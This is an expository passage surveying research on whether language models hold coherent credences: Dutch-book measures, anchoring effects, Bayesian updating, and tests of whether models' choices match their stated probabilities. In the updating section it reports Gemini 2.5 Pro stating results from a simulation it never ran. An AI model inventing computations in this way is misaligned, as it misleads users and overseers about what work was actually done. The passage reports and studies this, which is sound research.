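Answer frequencies and token probabilities are weak candidates for a model's credence, because a model that must answer yes or no may give the more likely answer almost every time, as the discussion of Hofweber and colleagues' formula showed. A stated probability is a better candidate, provided the model is sincere and can report its own confidence. None of the three is automatically a credence, since a credence should also guide choices, such as which bets to accept.

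### Dutch books and the nearest coherent forecast

The classic argument that incoherent credences are defective treats them as betting prices. The speaker whose credence is 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't will pay $0.70 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. These bets form a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Exactly one of them will win, so she pays $1.20, gets $1.00 back and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains.

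Bruno de Finetti proved that, for a finite set of events, a Dutch book exists if and only if the probabilities are incoherent. One direction is easy to prove. If the probabilities are coherent, every bet priced at them has an expected profit of zero, and so does any combination of those bets. A Dutch book is a combination that makes money in every possible outcome, so its expected profit would have to be positive, and therefore none can exist.

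Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use this theorem to measure how incoherent a model is. They imagine an arbitrageur who bets against the model's stated probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability the model states for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The arbitrageur chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, which is negative if he bets against it. His profit in outcome j is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The measure is the largest profit he can guarantee when his stakes add up to at most 1, ignoring their signs:

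ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

In the rain example, he sells the speaker half a unit of each bet and makes 0.10.

This profit equals the distance from the model's forecast to the nearest coherent one, if distance means the largest difference on any single event. The nearest coherent credences in the rain example are 0.6 and 0.4, and each differs from the speaker's by 0.10. The proof has four steps:

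1. A bet that guarantees a profit in every outcome also guarantees at least that profit on average, under any probability distribution over the outcomes. The converse holds too, since a distribution may give one outcome a probability of 1.
2. The minimax theorem allows us to reverse the order of choices without changing the result. We can therefore suppose that an opponent first picks the coherent forecast that is worst for the arbitrageur, who then picks his bets.
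3. Against a known forecast, the arbitrageur does best by staking everything on the event where it differs most from the model's probability. His expected profit is that difference.
4. The opponent therefore picks the coherent forecast whose largest difference from the model's is as small as possible.

If the model's probabilities are incoherent, this distance and the profit are both greater than zero, which gives the other half of de Finetti's theorem.

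In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, the model forecasts a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gives a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The arbitrageur buys a third of a unit on each narrow range and sells a third of a unit on the wide one:

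- He pays (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3, or about 0.2611.
- He receives 0.8167/3, or about 0.2722.
- If the return falls in the wide range, he collects a third of a unit on one bet and pays out a third on another. If it falls outside, nobody pays anything.

He keeps about 0.0111 either way. The smallest change that makes the three probabilities coherent is to raise the probability of each narrow range by 0.0111 and lower that of the wide range by the same amount, which gives about 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056.

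The measure depends on which events the researchers ask about, and asking about more events never lowers it. It also does not measure accuracy, so a model that was certain every share price would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would count as perfectly coherent.

### How incoherent models are

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The probability of A plus the probability of "B and not A" should equal the probability of "A or B", but the models' answers usually broke this rule and others like it. The errors resembled those that psychologists had found in people, as if each judgement had shifted towards the middle of the scale. Larger models made smaller errors, though all four models are now long out of date.

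Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 stock-days (a particular stock on a particular date). For each stock-day, they gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, usually without its name. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the researchers asked about each event in a new conversation.

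GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with 0.1994. The profit also measures how far a model's probabilities are from being coherent. On average, one could make GPT-OSS-120B coherent without moving any of its 14 probabilities by more than about 0.2 percentage points, but at least one of Mistral's would have to move by about 20. Rounding can't explain even GPT-OSS-120B's small errors, since the models gave four decimal places. Still, an interpreter could take its probabilities at face value for almost any purpose.

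Accuracy varied much less than coherence. The models' average Brier scores, for which lower is better, ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation of 0.91). However, models had little room to differ in accuracy because the next day's stock return is very hard for anyone to predict. The contrast might be smaller on questions where knowledge helps more.

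GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, so random sampling doesn't explain its incoherence, and averaging the repetitions helped only slightly. The model was more incoherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, even when the number of events stayed the same. We would expect this if it worked out each answer separately, because separate answers can conflict in more ways when the events are connected in more ways.

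### Wording and irrelevant detail

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompt, using GPT-OSS-120B throughout:

| Change to the prompt | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| Show how often past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Tell the model to count these frequencies and start from them | Much higher |
| Name the company | Somewhat higher |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Much higher |
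| Ask about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Almost zero |

Oddly, telling the model how to make a forecast made it less coherent, possibly because it had to count 60 returns again in every conversation and miscounted differently each time. Incoherence fell when the prompt supplied the counts.

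The researchers also added short notes from the person asking for the forecast. Most of these notes increased incoherence, some of them about tenfold. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%". Even mentions of a phone battery at 70% and a morning coffee had an effect.

An irrelevant number can make a model's probabilities incoherent. Suppose the model would normally give an event 0.16 and its complement 0.84, and that mentioning 70% moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. Asked about each in a separate conversation, the model would answer 0.214 and 0.826, which add up to 1.04. The event's probability rises by 0.054, but its complement's falls by only 0.014. If the user's optimism were evidence about the stock, it should have moved the two probabilities by equal amounts in opposite directions.

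An interpreter who asks a model for its credences should therefore keep possible anchors, including her own guess, out of the prompt. She should also ask about the complement in a separate conversation, because she can't tell from a single number whether something has distorted it.

### One conversation or many

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 questions at once, and Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference in other models. They used 30 scenarios built on forecasting questions, such as whether a film would score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. Ten scenarios tested each of three rules:

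- **Normalization.** The probabilities of events that exclude each other and cover every possibility add up to 1.
- **Monotonicity.** A score of 95% or higher can't be more likely than a score of 90% or higher.
- **Extensionality.** Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability.

When the researchers asked each question in a new conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one conversation, violations became much less common in all three models. Gemini's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma broke a rule in only one of 30 scenarios. These figures count violations but don't measure their size.

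Filbry and colleagues take this to suggest that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation that all their conversations share. The results fit that explanation, but coherence is easy to achieve within a conversation. A model that has just given a 30% chance to a score of 95% or higher can find the chance of a lower score by subtracting from 100, so its second answer is evidence of its arithmetic but not of its beliefs about films.

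To find out whether the numbers come from a prior opinion, the interpreter can ask the questions in reverse order in a new conversation. If the model first gives a score below 95% a 55% chance and then gives a score of 95% or higher a 45% chance, the probabilities are coherent within each conversation but differ between the two. In each conversation, the first number determined the second. The interpreter could attribute a coherent set of credences to each instance, but she would have no evidence that the model had any of them before she asked.

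### Updating on evidence

Coherence also applies to how credences change. To update by Bayes' rule, we multiply our credence in each hypothesis by the probability of what we observed given that hypothesis, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

Filbry and colleagues tested this with ProteinWorld, a set of puzzles about fictional proteins that could not have been in any model's training data. In one puzzle, an unknown sample is equally likely to be any of four proteins, and a test measures one of its properties as −1.4657. Two of the proteins almost never produce such a value. For the other two, Xylocorein and Nebulase, the probability densities at that value are about 0.354 and 0.012. The correct probability for Xylocorein is therefore 0.354/(0.354 + 0.012), or 0.967. Gemma 4 31B's answer was 0.643 without reasoning and 0.967 with it.

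Over a series of experiments, none of the five models updated accurately without reasoning. By the end, they all gave the correct protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian program did. With reasoning, recent models came close to the right answers, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

A harder version has no exact formula, so one has to estimate the answer by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation, but it could not run code and reported results from a simulation it had never run. The table shows one puzzle, with correct values estimated by simulation.

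| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

If a model makes up the calculation behind a stated probability of 0.847, the number isn't a report of a credence. A correct answer, though, shows only that the model can do the calculation when the prompt supplies all the numbers. Similarly, a student who solves a problem about coloured balls in an urn hasn't shown how she changes her mind about politics.

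Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing the models' own opinions with a game of twenty questions about animals. They compared each model's probabilities with those implied by its own judgements of how well each animal fitted each answer. Without reasoning, the models' probabilities diverged widely from the implied ones after a few questions, but with reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

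Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used token probabilities instead. In one example, they measured how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with "William Shakespeare" or "Jane Austen", before and after adding a remark that the speaker preferred reading social observers. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log odds should equal the log of the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the remark fits one author than the other. They got this ratio from the same model by naming each author first and measuring the probability of the remark.

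The correlation between expected and actual changes rose with model size, from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for Qwen 2.5 14B. But every model changed its probabilities too little. For Qwen, the slope was 0.48, so a remark that should have multiplied the odds by 10 would typically have multiplied them by about 3. Imran and colleagues suspect this is connected with how improbable the remarks were as text. The models they tested had been trained only to predict text, and they say it is unclear whether token probabilities are a good stand-in for credences. One reason for doubt in the example is that the model is predicting which author an imaginary speaker will name, so its probabilities are at best credences about that speaker.

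### Drift without evidence

A coherent speaker's current credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she is 60% sure of something now but expects to be 75% sure after the next piece of news, whatever it turns out to be, she should be 75% sure already. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to any system that makes and updates predictions.

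Breaking the rule exposes the speaker to a Dutch book over time. An arbitrageur buys a bet from her at 0.60, arranges to sell it back after the news, and uses side bets on the news to guarantee a profit. Reason and colleagues calculate that, if D is the difference between her current and expected predictions, his guaranteed profit is at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of her money, or about 13% when D is 0.15.

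*From Drift to Coherence* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B received no new information except its own earlier answers. The researchers told the model to answer a multiple-choice question repeatedly, one answer per line, and recorded its token probabilities at each step. Averaged over many runs, the probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with five answers that the model had given independently removed most of this drift.

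The settled probabilities don't necessarily best represent what the model thinks. The researchers suggest that they are its true beliefs, which it can't reach at once, but their accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the probabilities from repeated answering picked the right answer 50% of the time, while simply asking the model gave the right answer 78% of the time. Repeated answering also reached 78% when it started with five independent answers. The instruction to write a list may have led the model to vary its answers and then continue the pattern it had created.

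### Would a perfect model of text be coherent?

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) argues that some incoherence across contexts comes from learning to predict text and would remain even if a model predicted text perfectly. Suppose half of all writers on okapis say that okapis chew the cud, half deny it, and no writer contradicts themselves. Those who affirm it write formally 80% of the time, and those who deny it write formally 20% of the time.

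If the writer of a formal prompt has an 80% chance of affirming that okapis chew cud, and the writer of a chatty prompt has a 20% chance, a perfect predictor of text gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 in the formal context and 0.2 in the chatty one. An arbitrageur can buy a bet that okapis chew cud at 0.2 in the chatty context and sell the same bet at 0.8 in the formal one. The two bets cancel out, so he keeps 0.6 whether or not okapis chew cud.

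If the two groups use their preferred styles with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the model's probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, and the difference is ρ. A bettor who exploits this difference makes a profit of ρ/2 per unit staked, because he takes two bets. Within each context, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" still add up to 1. More text or a larger model would not remove the difference, because this model already predicts the text as well as possible.

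The arithmetic is correct, but what it shows depends on several assumptions, including that the model's number is a credence about okapis. An objector can say that the model has done nothing irrational, since style is evidence about who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that a user's wording or language is no evidence about okapis, so people who rely on the model for answers need the same number each time. Users do need that, but the reply also suggests that 0.8 and 0.2 are the probabilities that two different kinds of writer will say yes, rather than credences in one proposition. Both numbers can then be correct. In that case, the result is a reason not to treat the token probabilities of a model that only predicts text as credences about the world.

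Another assumption is that writers disagree a lot. If 99% of them affirm the claim and the styles are as informative as before, the probabilities are 0.997 and 0.961, a difference of less than 0.04. The theorem therefore predicts serious incoherence on disputed topics but very little on settled questions, such as what the capital of France is.

The argument also leaves out training after the text-prediction stage. A model rewarded for the true answer in every style would ideally give the same answer in every style, although nothing in that training compares one style with another. Dragonevskiy holds that only a training objective that compares styles can close the gap. This is too strong as a general claim, but the paper's experiments give it some support. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B on true answers did not reduce the profit available from asking in two formats, which was 0.097 before training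 and 0.116 after. Adding a penalty for differences that an arbitrageur could exploit reduced it to 0.041. Both results come from questions outside the training set.

Evidence that the theorem explains the behaviour of real models is weaker. Dragonevskiy gave four small models the same propositions as yes-or-no questions in Russian and true-or-false questions in English. The average profit per unit staked was 0.151 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 0.021 for the 3B version, 0.064 for the 7B version and 0.070 for SmolLM3 3B. Dragonevskiy made this comparison after the planned test, which looked mainly at incoherence within one format, had found very little. The work has had no external peer review.

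A poor command of Russian could produce the same differences, and so could an error in reading the answers, which happened three times during the project. The 7B model was coherent about capital cities but not about which of two mountains is higher or which of two rivers is longer. Writers rarely disagree about the lengths of rivers, so the model's ignorance is a more natural explanation for this incoherence than a mixture of authors. A direct test would be to train models on text in which researchers control how closely style goes with opinion (ρ), and check whether the difference in probability grows with ρ.

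### Attributing credences to an incoherent speaker

No coherent set of credences matches an incoherent speaker's numbers, so the interpreter has to decide how far to depart from them. The most obvious choice is the nearest coherent assignment, such as 0.6 and 0.4 for the speaker who gave 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. Like dropping as few assertions as possible, this stays as close to what the speaker said as coherence allows.

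Which single probability is nearest to a model's conflicting answers depends on how we measure distance. Suppose a model puts the chance that okapis chew the cud at 0.80 in two conversations and 0.50 in a third. Minimising the largest difference from these answers gives 0.65, halfway between the extremes. Minimising the sum of squared differences gives the average, 0.70. The average makes better use of repeated measurements, but it lets one answer count many times if the interpreter keeps asking in the wording that produces it.

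Another advantage of squared distance, which Dragonevskiy notes in extending an earlier result, is that the coherent assignment nearest to an incoherent one has a better Brier score whichever statements turn out to be true. A better Brier score doesn't guarantee that more answers fall on the right side of 0.5. Dragonevskiy also adjusted a small model's probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, using the largest difference as the distance instead. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a statement and its negation but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases.

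The coherent assignment nearest to a speaker's stated probabilities may not match what she believes. Suppose her real credences in two mutually exclusive events are 0.10 each, and her credence that one or the other will happen is 0.20. If she states each number a fifth of the way towards 0.5, as in the human-like pattern that Zhu and Griffiths found, she will say 0.18, 0.18 and 0.26. The nearest coherent assignment is about 0.147, 0.147 and 0.293, which overstates all three credences by nearly half. An interpreter who knew about the distortion could undo it and recover her real credences. Interpreters should therefore look for a systematic error first, and use the nearest coherent assignment only as a fallback when the errors have no pattern.

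It is often more honest to report a range than a single number. The guaranteed profit in Andrews and Sarkar's measure is useful here because it equals the smallest margin of error that would make the speaker's numbers compatible with a coherent assignment. For the rain speaker, a margin of 0.10 turns 0.7 and 0.5 into the ranges 0.6–0.8 and 0.4–0.6, which just include the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4. For the stock forecasts, the average margin would be about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. These are minimum margins, because the measure does not detect an error that affects every answer in a coherent way.

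The interpreter can also attribute a range of credences to a model without choosing exact values. If a coherent model's credences in "the okapi belongs to the giraffe family" and "if it does, it chews the cud" are each between 0.90 and 0.95, its credence that okapis chew the cud must be between 0.80 and 0.95.

If a model's stated probabilities vary with context in a regular way, the interpreter should keep them separate. Suppose a model gives 0.8 whenever the question is formal and 0.2 whenever it is chatty. An average near 0.5 would attribute a degree of uncertainty that the model never expresses. Two sets of credences, each coherent and each tied to a style of question, would predict its answers better. This is fragmentation again, with credences in place of full beliefs, and the interpreter should test it on new questions in the same way.

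Sometimes she should attribute no credence, and the case for this is strong when the model's stated probability changes with the user's phone battery level, when its answers range over most of the scale, or when it invented the calculation behind its figure. Even coherent answers don't guarantee a credence. Some of the models that Dragonevskiy trained to avoid Dutch books learned to give 0.5 to every statement and 0.5 to its negation. An arbitrageur can't exploit these answers, but they are no evidence of a credence about okapis.

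## Whether models' choices match the probabilities they state

A model's stated probabilities can be coherent yet unrelated to anything else it does. Suppose a model says there is an 80% chance that okapis chew the cud. A keeper then tells it that one of her okapis keeps chewing hours after its last meal, and asks whether to pay for a vet. If the model treats the chewing as an alarming symptom and tells her to pay, its advice doesn't reflect the 80%. An interpreter who saw only the stated probability would attribute to the model a credence it doesn't act on.

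Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that training may lead a model to state distorted probabilities while other quantities govern its decisions. Comparing a model's statements with its decisions is different from checking its calibration, which means that the things it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. A speaker can sincerely hold badly calibrated beliefs and act on them.

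Choices don't reveal credences on their own, because they also depend on what the chooser wants. A man who takes an umbrella may think rain is likely, or he may hate getting wet. Researchers who study people usually assume some preferences, for instance that people prefer more money to less. Yamin and colleagues think such assumptions are hard to justify for a language model, so they looked for tests that work whatever the model's preferences are.

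### Two tests of a stated belief

The researchers describe a patient to a model and ask for the probability (p) that the patient has a condition. In a separate conversation, so that neither answer influences the other, they describe the same patient and ask for a decision (a). The researchers know whether the patient has the condition (θ), but the model doesn't.

If p contains everything the model has worked out about the patient's condition, the decision can't reveal any more about it. So for every decision:

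Pr(a | θ, p) = Pr(a | p)

Among patients to whom it assigns the same probability, the model should make each decision at the same rate for those who have the condition and those who don't. Statisticians call this conditional independence and write it a ⊥ θ | p.

Here is an agent that fails the test. A model gives each of 100 okapis a 30% chance of having a stomach infection, and 30 of them have one. Asked separately which animals to test, it answers as follows:

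| Advice | Infected | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Don't test | 6 | 54 | 60 |

The 30% estimate is perfectly calibrated. But the model recommends testing 80% of the infected animals and only 23% of the healthy ones, when the formula requires 40% of each. As a result, the chance of infection is 60% for an animal it recommends testing and 10% for one it doesn't. A model's choices can distinguish animals that its stated probabilities treat alike only if, in the words of Yamin and colleagues, models "know more than they say". Caution about risk can't explain this, because a cautious agent might test more of the animals it puts at 30% but would have no way to pick out the infected ones.

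An agent that states random numbers and makes random decisions would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues add another. As the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more if the condition is present. With two actions, this means that the model must not become less likely to recommend a test as its stated probability rises. With more actions, let dₐ be how much better action a is when the condition is present than when it is absent, and let qₐ(p) be how often the model chooses a at probability p. Then for any p lower than p′:

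Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(p′) dₐ

For example, a model can diagnose the patient as ill, diagnose her as healthy or decline to decide. If we set dₐ to 1 for ill, 0 for healthy and 0.5 for declining, the model can decline often in the middle of the probability scale and rarely at either end, and still pass. The researchers don't know the true values of dₐ, so a model passes if at least one set of values that aren't all equal satisfies the inequality.

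Yamin and colleagues prove that the two tests together are as strong as possible without assumptions about the model's preferences. A model passes both exactly when its choices could have come from an agent that held the stated probabilities and tended to choose what it expected to be best, with some randomness. They do assume that the agent's preferences depend only on the action and the outcome. Otherwise, one could explain any decision as a preference for making it for that particular patient.

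### Results on clinical tasks

The researchers ran the tests on four medical problems, using 200 patient descriptions for each and repeating every question five times. To see how much the stated probabilities left out, they trained a program to predict the patient's condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows the percentage by which adding the decision reduced the program's squared error. For the okapi infections, the reduction would be about 29%.

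| Model | Heart disease | Infant crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4 | 6.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 30.1 | 15.2 |

A separate statistical test found some leftover information in all 16 combinations of model and task. Recalibrating the stated probabilities did not remove it. But the amounts are small except in Llama's results and the heart disease task, and the averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning are statistically compatible with zero.

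On the second test, choices clearly moved in order with the stated probability in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more, including all four for diabetes, were compatible with this pattern but showed no clear movement. Only Llama's choices on fever clearly moved in the wrong direction.

The leftover information may reflect noise in the stated probabilities rather than knowledge that a model has and fails to state. When the researchers repeated the same request for a probability, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If the stated probability and the decision are both noisy readings of the model's opinion, the two together predict the truth better than one alone, so noise alone could make a model fail the first test.

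Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the stated probabilities were coherent. They checked whether a patient's overall risk equalled the average of her risks under each possible value of an unknown attribute, weighted by the probability of that value. The models often failed this test, and those whose decisions matched their stated probabilities did not necessarily do better. An interpreter therefore needs to test coherence and choices separately.

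### One belief behind sixteen answers

In a later paper, Smolin and Wilder suppose that a model has a latent belief, a single degree of belief z that nobody observes directly. They treat the model's stated probability, like its decisions, as a noisy reading of z. They then ask whether an observer who infers z from some of the model's answers can predict the rest. Wilder also co-wrote the first paper, so the two papers are not fully independent.

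They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- **Kidney disease.** Does a patient from a US health survey have chronic kidney disease?
- **Werewolf.** In this party game, players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. Given a partial transcript, is a particular player one?
- **Social science.** Which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average response?

For each case, the researchers collected 16 outputs from every model. Three were reports of how likely the event was: a number, a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five ranges. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions under stated conditions, in four matched sets of three. In one set, the model is told to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, asked whether to screen if missing a case is four times as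 bad as screening a healthy person, and offered a bet that gains 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 if she isn't. If p is the probability of disease, the bet's expected gain is 4p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is above 0.20. The three versions are therefore the same decision for anyone who wants the best average result.

The formula that connects belief to choice is:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

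Here aⱼ = 1 means that the model answers yes to decision j, and logit(x) is the log of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). The model answers yes half the time when logit(z) equals −αⱼ/βⱼ, and βⱼ controls how sharply its choices change around that point. Suppose that point is a belief of 0.20. If β is 2, the model answers yes about 88% of the time when its belief is 0.40 and about 16% of the time when it is 0.10. If β is 0.3, the figures are 57% and 44%, so the belief has little effect on the choice. The stated probability varies randomly around z, which fixes the scale of z.

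Without these restrictions on the formula, z could encode all 16 answers, because a single number can have unlimited decimal places. Smolin and Wilder require that a stronger belief always make a yes more likely, as it would if the model preferred one action when the event happens and the other when it doesn't.

### How well the latent belief predicts

The researchers estimated α and β for each model and domain using some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They measured accuracy by concordance, which takes pairs of cases with different answers and counts the share that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5.

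For the most capable of the nine models, concordance was between 0.80 and 0.95, and the predictions explained about 60–90% of the variation in the outputs. Weaker models scored much lower, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability, from Gemma 3 4B at the weak end to models such as GPT-5.6 Terra at the strong end.

Smolin and Wilder then tested the formula on kinds of choices they hadn't used to fit it. They fitted it to two of the three framings and predicted choices in the third, or fitted it to two domains and predicted choices in the other. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked choices almost perfectly and still explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy fell considerably.

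Allowing two latent numbers per case instead of one didn't improve the predictions, as it should have if a model used one opinion for betting and another for medical advice.

An interpreter rarely has 16 answers, so it is useful to know how much she can learn from one. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based only on the stated probability with predictions based on all the other outputs, counting only accuracy above chance. If all those outputs give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.86, where chance is 0.50, the stated probability recovers 0.36/0.40, or 90%. The share was over 90% for the best models. In weak models, the stated probability was a worse summary of the latent belief, and the latent belief itself predicted less.

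This suggests that an interpreter can often find out what a strong model believes by asking it. It also fits with noise explaining some of the leftover information in the clinical tests. When the researchers controlled for the latent belief, capable models' decisions added little information about the true outcome (less than 5% relative to how common the outcome was). The comparison is imperfect, though, because they calculated the latent belief partly from the same decisions.

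### The right order on the wrong scale

A model's choices can follow its beliefs closely and still conflict with the probabilities it states. For example, a model might accept the 4-to-1 bet only when its belief is above 40%, although the bet is worth taking above 20%. An observer who knows this threshold can predict the model's bets very well. But whenever the model states a probability between 20% and 40%, it turns down a bet that is favourable at that probability.

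Smolin and Wilder found this pattern in weaker models. They compared the tipping points they had inferred with the ones the prompts specified, and show the results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. The weaker models' tipping points changed with the framing, even when the payoffs were equivalent, and were often higher when the prompt described the choice as a bet. Terra came closest to following the instructions, and framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. A higher tipping point for bets could reflect a dislike of risk, so Smolin and Wilder don't claim that these effects are irrational.

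They conclude that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. The interpreter can say that such a model is more confident of one claim than another, but not that its credence in either is exactly 0.30. Before she infers a credence about okapis from a bet, she should use bets about other animals to find out how high the model's probability usually has to be for it to accept one.

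### What the reasoning adds

When a model gives two different probabilities for the same patient, the difference may come from chance in the final answer or from the reasoning that preceded it. To separate these, Smolin and Wilder chose 30 cases in each domain and had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning about each, without telling them to commit to a number. The researchers then asked for a probability at the end of each piece and sampled five independent answers, for a total of 750 probabilities per model in each domain.

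About half the variance in the probabilities a model stated for a given patient came from differences in the reasoning it had written beforehand. If the answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, differences in reasoning alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points, as would the variation among answers that follow the same reasoning. The figure leaves out differences between patients, which may be much larger, so it doesn't mean that half of a model's belief comes from its reasoning.

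In a follow-up, the researchers wrote 20 pieces of reasoning per case and collected all 16 outputs after each. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning helped to predict answers that followed another, so conversations with the same model tended to share beliefs. But predictions were generally better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning. This supports distinguishing the instance from the model when asking who holds the belief, at least some of the time.

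It also shows how to compare a statement with a choice fairly. If the interpreter asks for a probability and then a decision in the same conversation, the model may make the second answer match the first. If she uses two new conversations, the model may reason its way to a different belief in each. She can avoid both problems by copying a conversation after the model has reasoned, then asking for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other.

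### Bets against stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, report less favourable results. They asked seven models about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, and recorded each model's stated probability and its token probability. They then showed each model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its own beliefs, to maximise either its expected money or the expected logarithm of its money.

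If a model's probability p is higher than the market's probability m, the model should stake everything on yes to maximise its expected money. To maximise the expected logarithm of its money, it should stake a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m), which is 20% if p is 0.60 and m is 0.50. When the goal was to maximise the logarithm, most models' bets were further from the correct ones than if they had never bet.

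Poor arithmetic could explain badly sized bets, so Pal and colleagues also checked whether the models bet on the side their stated probabilities favored. No model did so more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and the GPT models mostly bet on the wrong side. But the directions of the models' bets under the two instructions had a correlation of about 85–90%. Pal and colleagues infer that the models' actions are consistent with each other but not with the elicited beliefs. Such a model might avoid a Dutch book on its bets if they follow some other coherent set of probabilities.

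A simple mistake could also produce a steady tendency. Suppose a model gives an event 60% and the market gives it 75%. The model should bet on no, since by its own estimate the market overprices yes. A model that bets on yes because it expects the event to happen has ignored the price. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, but that doesn't show that they compared the two probabilities correctly here.

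Moving an estimate towards the market's can't explain a bet on yes. A sensible forecaster might move her own 60% towards the market's 75%, but if she moved only part of the way, she would still think yes overpriced and would make a smaller bet on no. If she accepted the market's figure completely, she would make no bet.

Pal and colleagues also tested whether models defend their answers more often when they are more confident. They scored this from −1 to +1, where +1 means that confidence and firmness always rise together. GPT-4o scored 0.84 on average and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.59 when they measured confidence by how often the model repeated an answer, but only 0.04 when they used token probabilities. Whether Llama acts on its confidence therefore depends on which measure of confidence the interpreter uses.

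### Reconciling the results

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two papers use different measures. Smolin and Wilder's main measure tests whether choices rise and fall with belief, and it adjusts for a misplaced threshold. Pal and colleagues count every choice on the wrong side of the market price as an inconsistency. The model that accepts a bet only above 0.40 would do very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

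Reasoning may also explain part of the difference. All 16 of Smolin and Wilder's prompts asked the model to reason before it answered. Pal and colleagues obtained token probabilities by asking for a single letter, T or F, so the model couldn't reason first. If reasoning changes a model's belief, a bet made after reasoning may not match a probability given without it.

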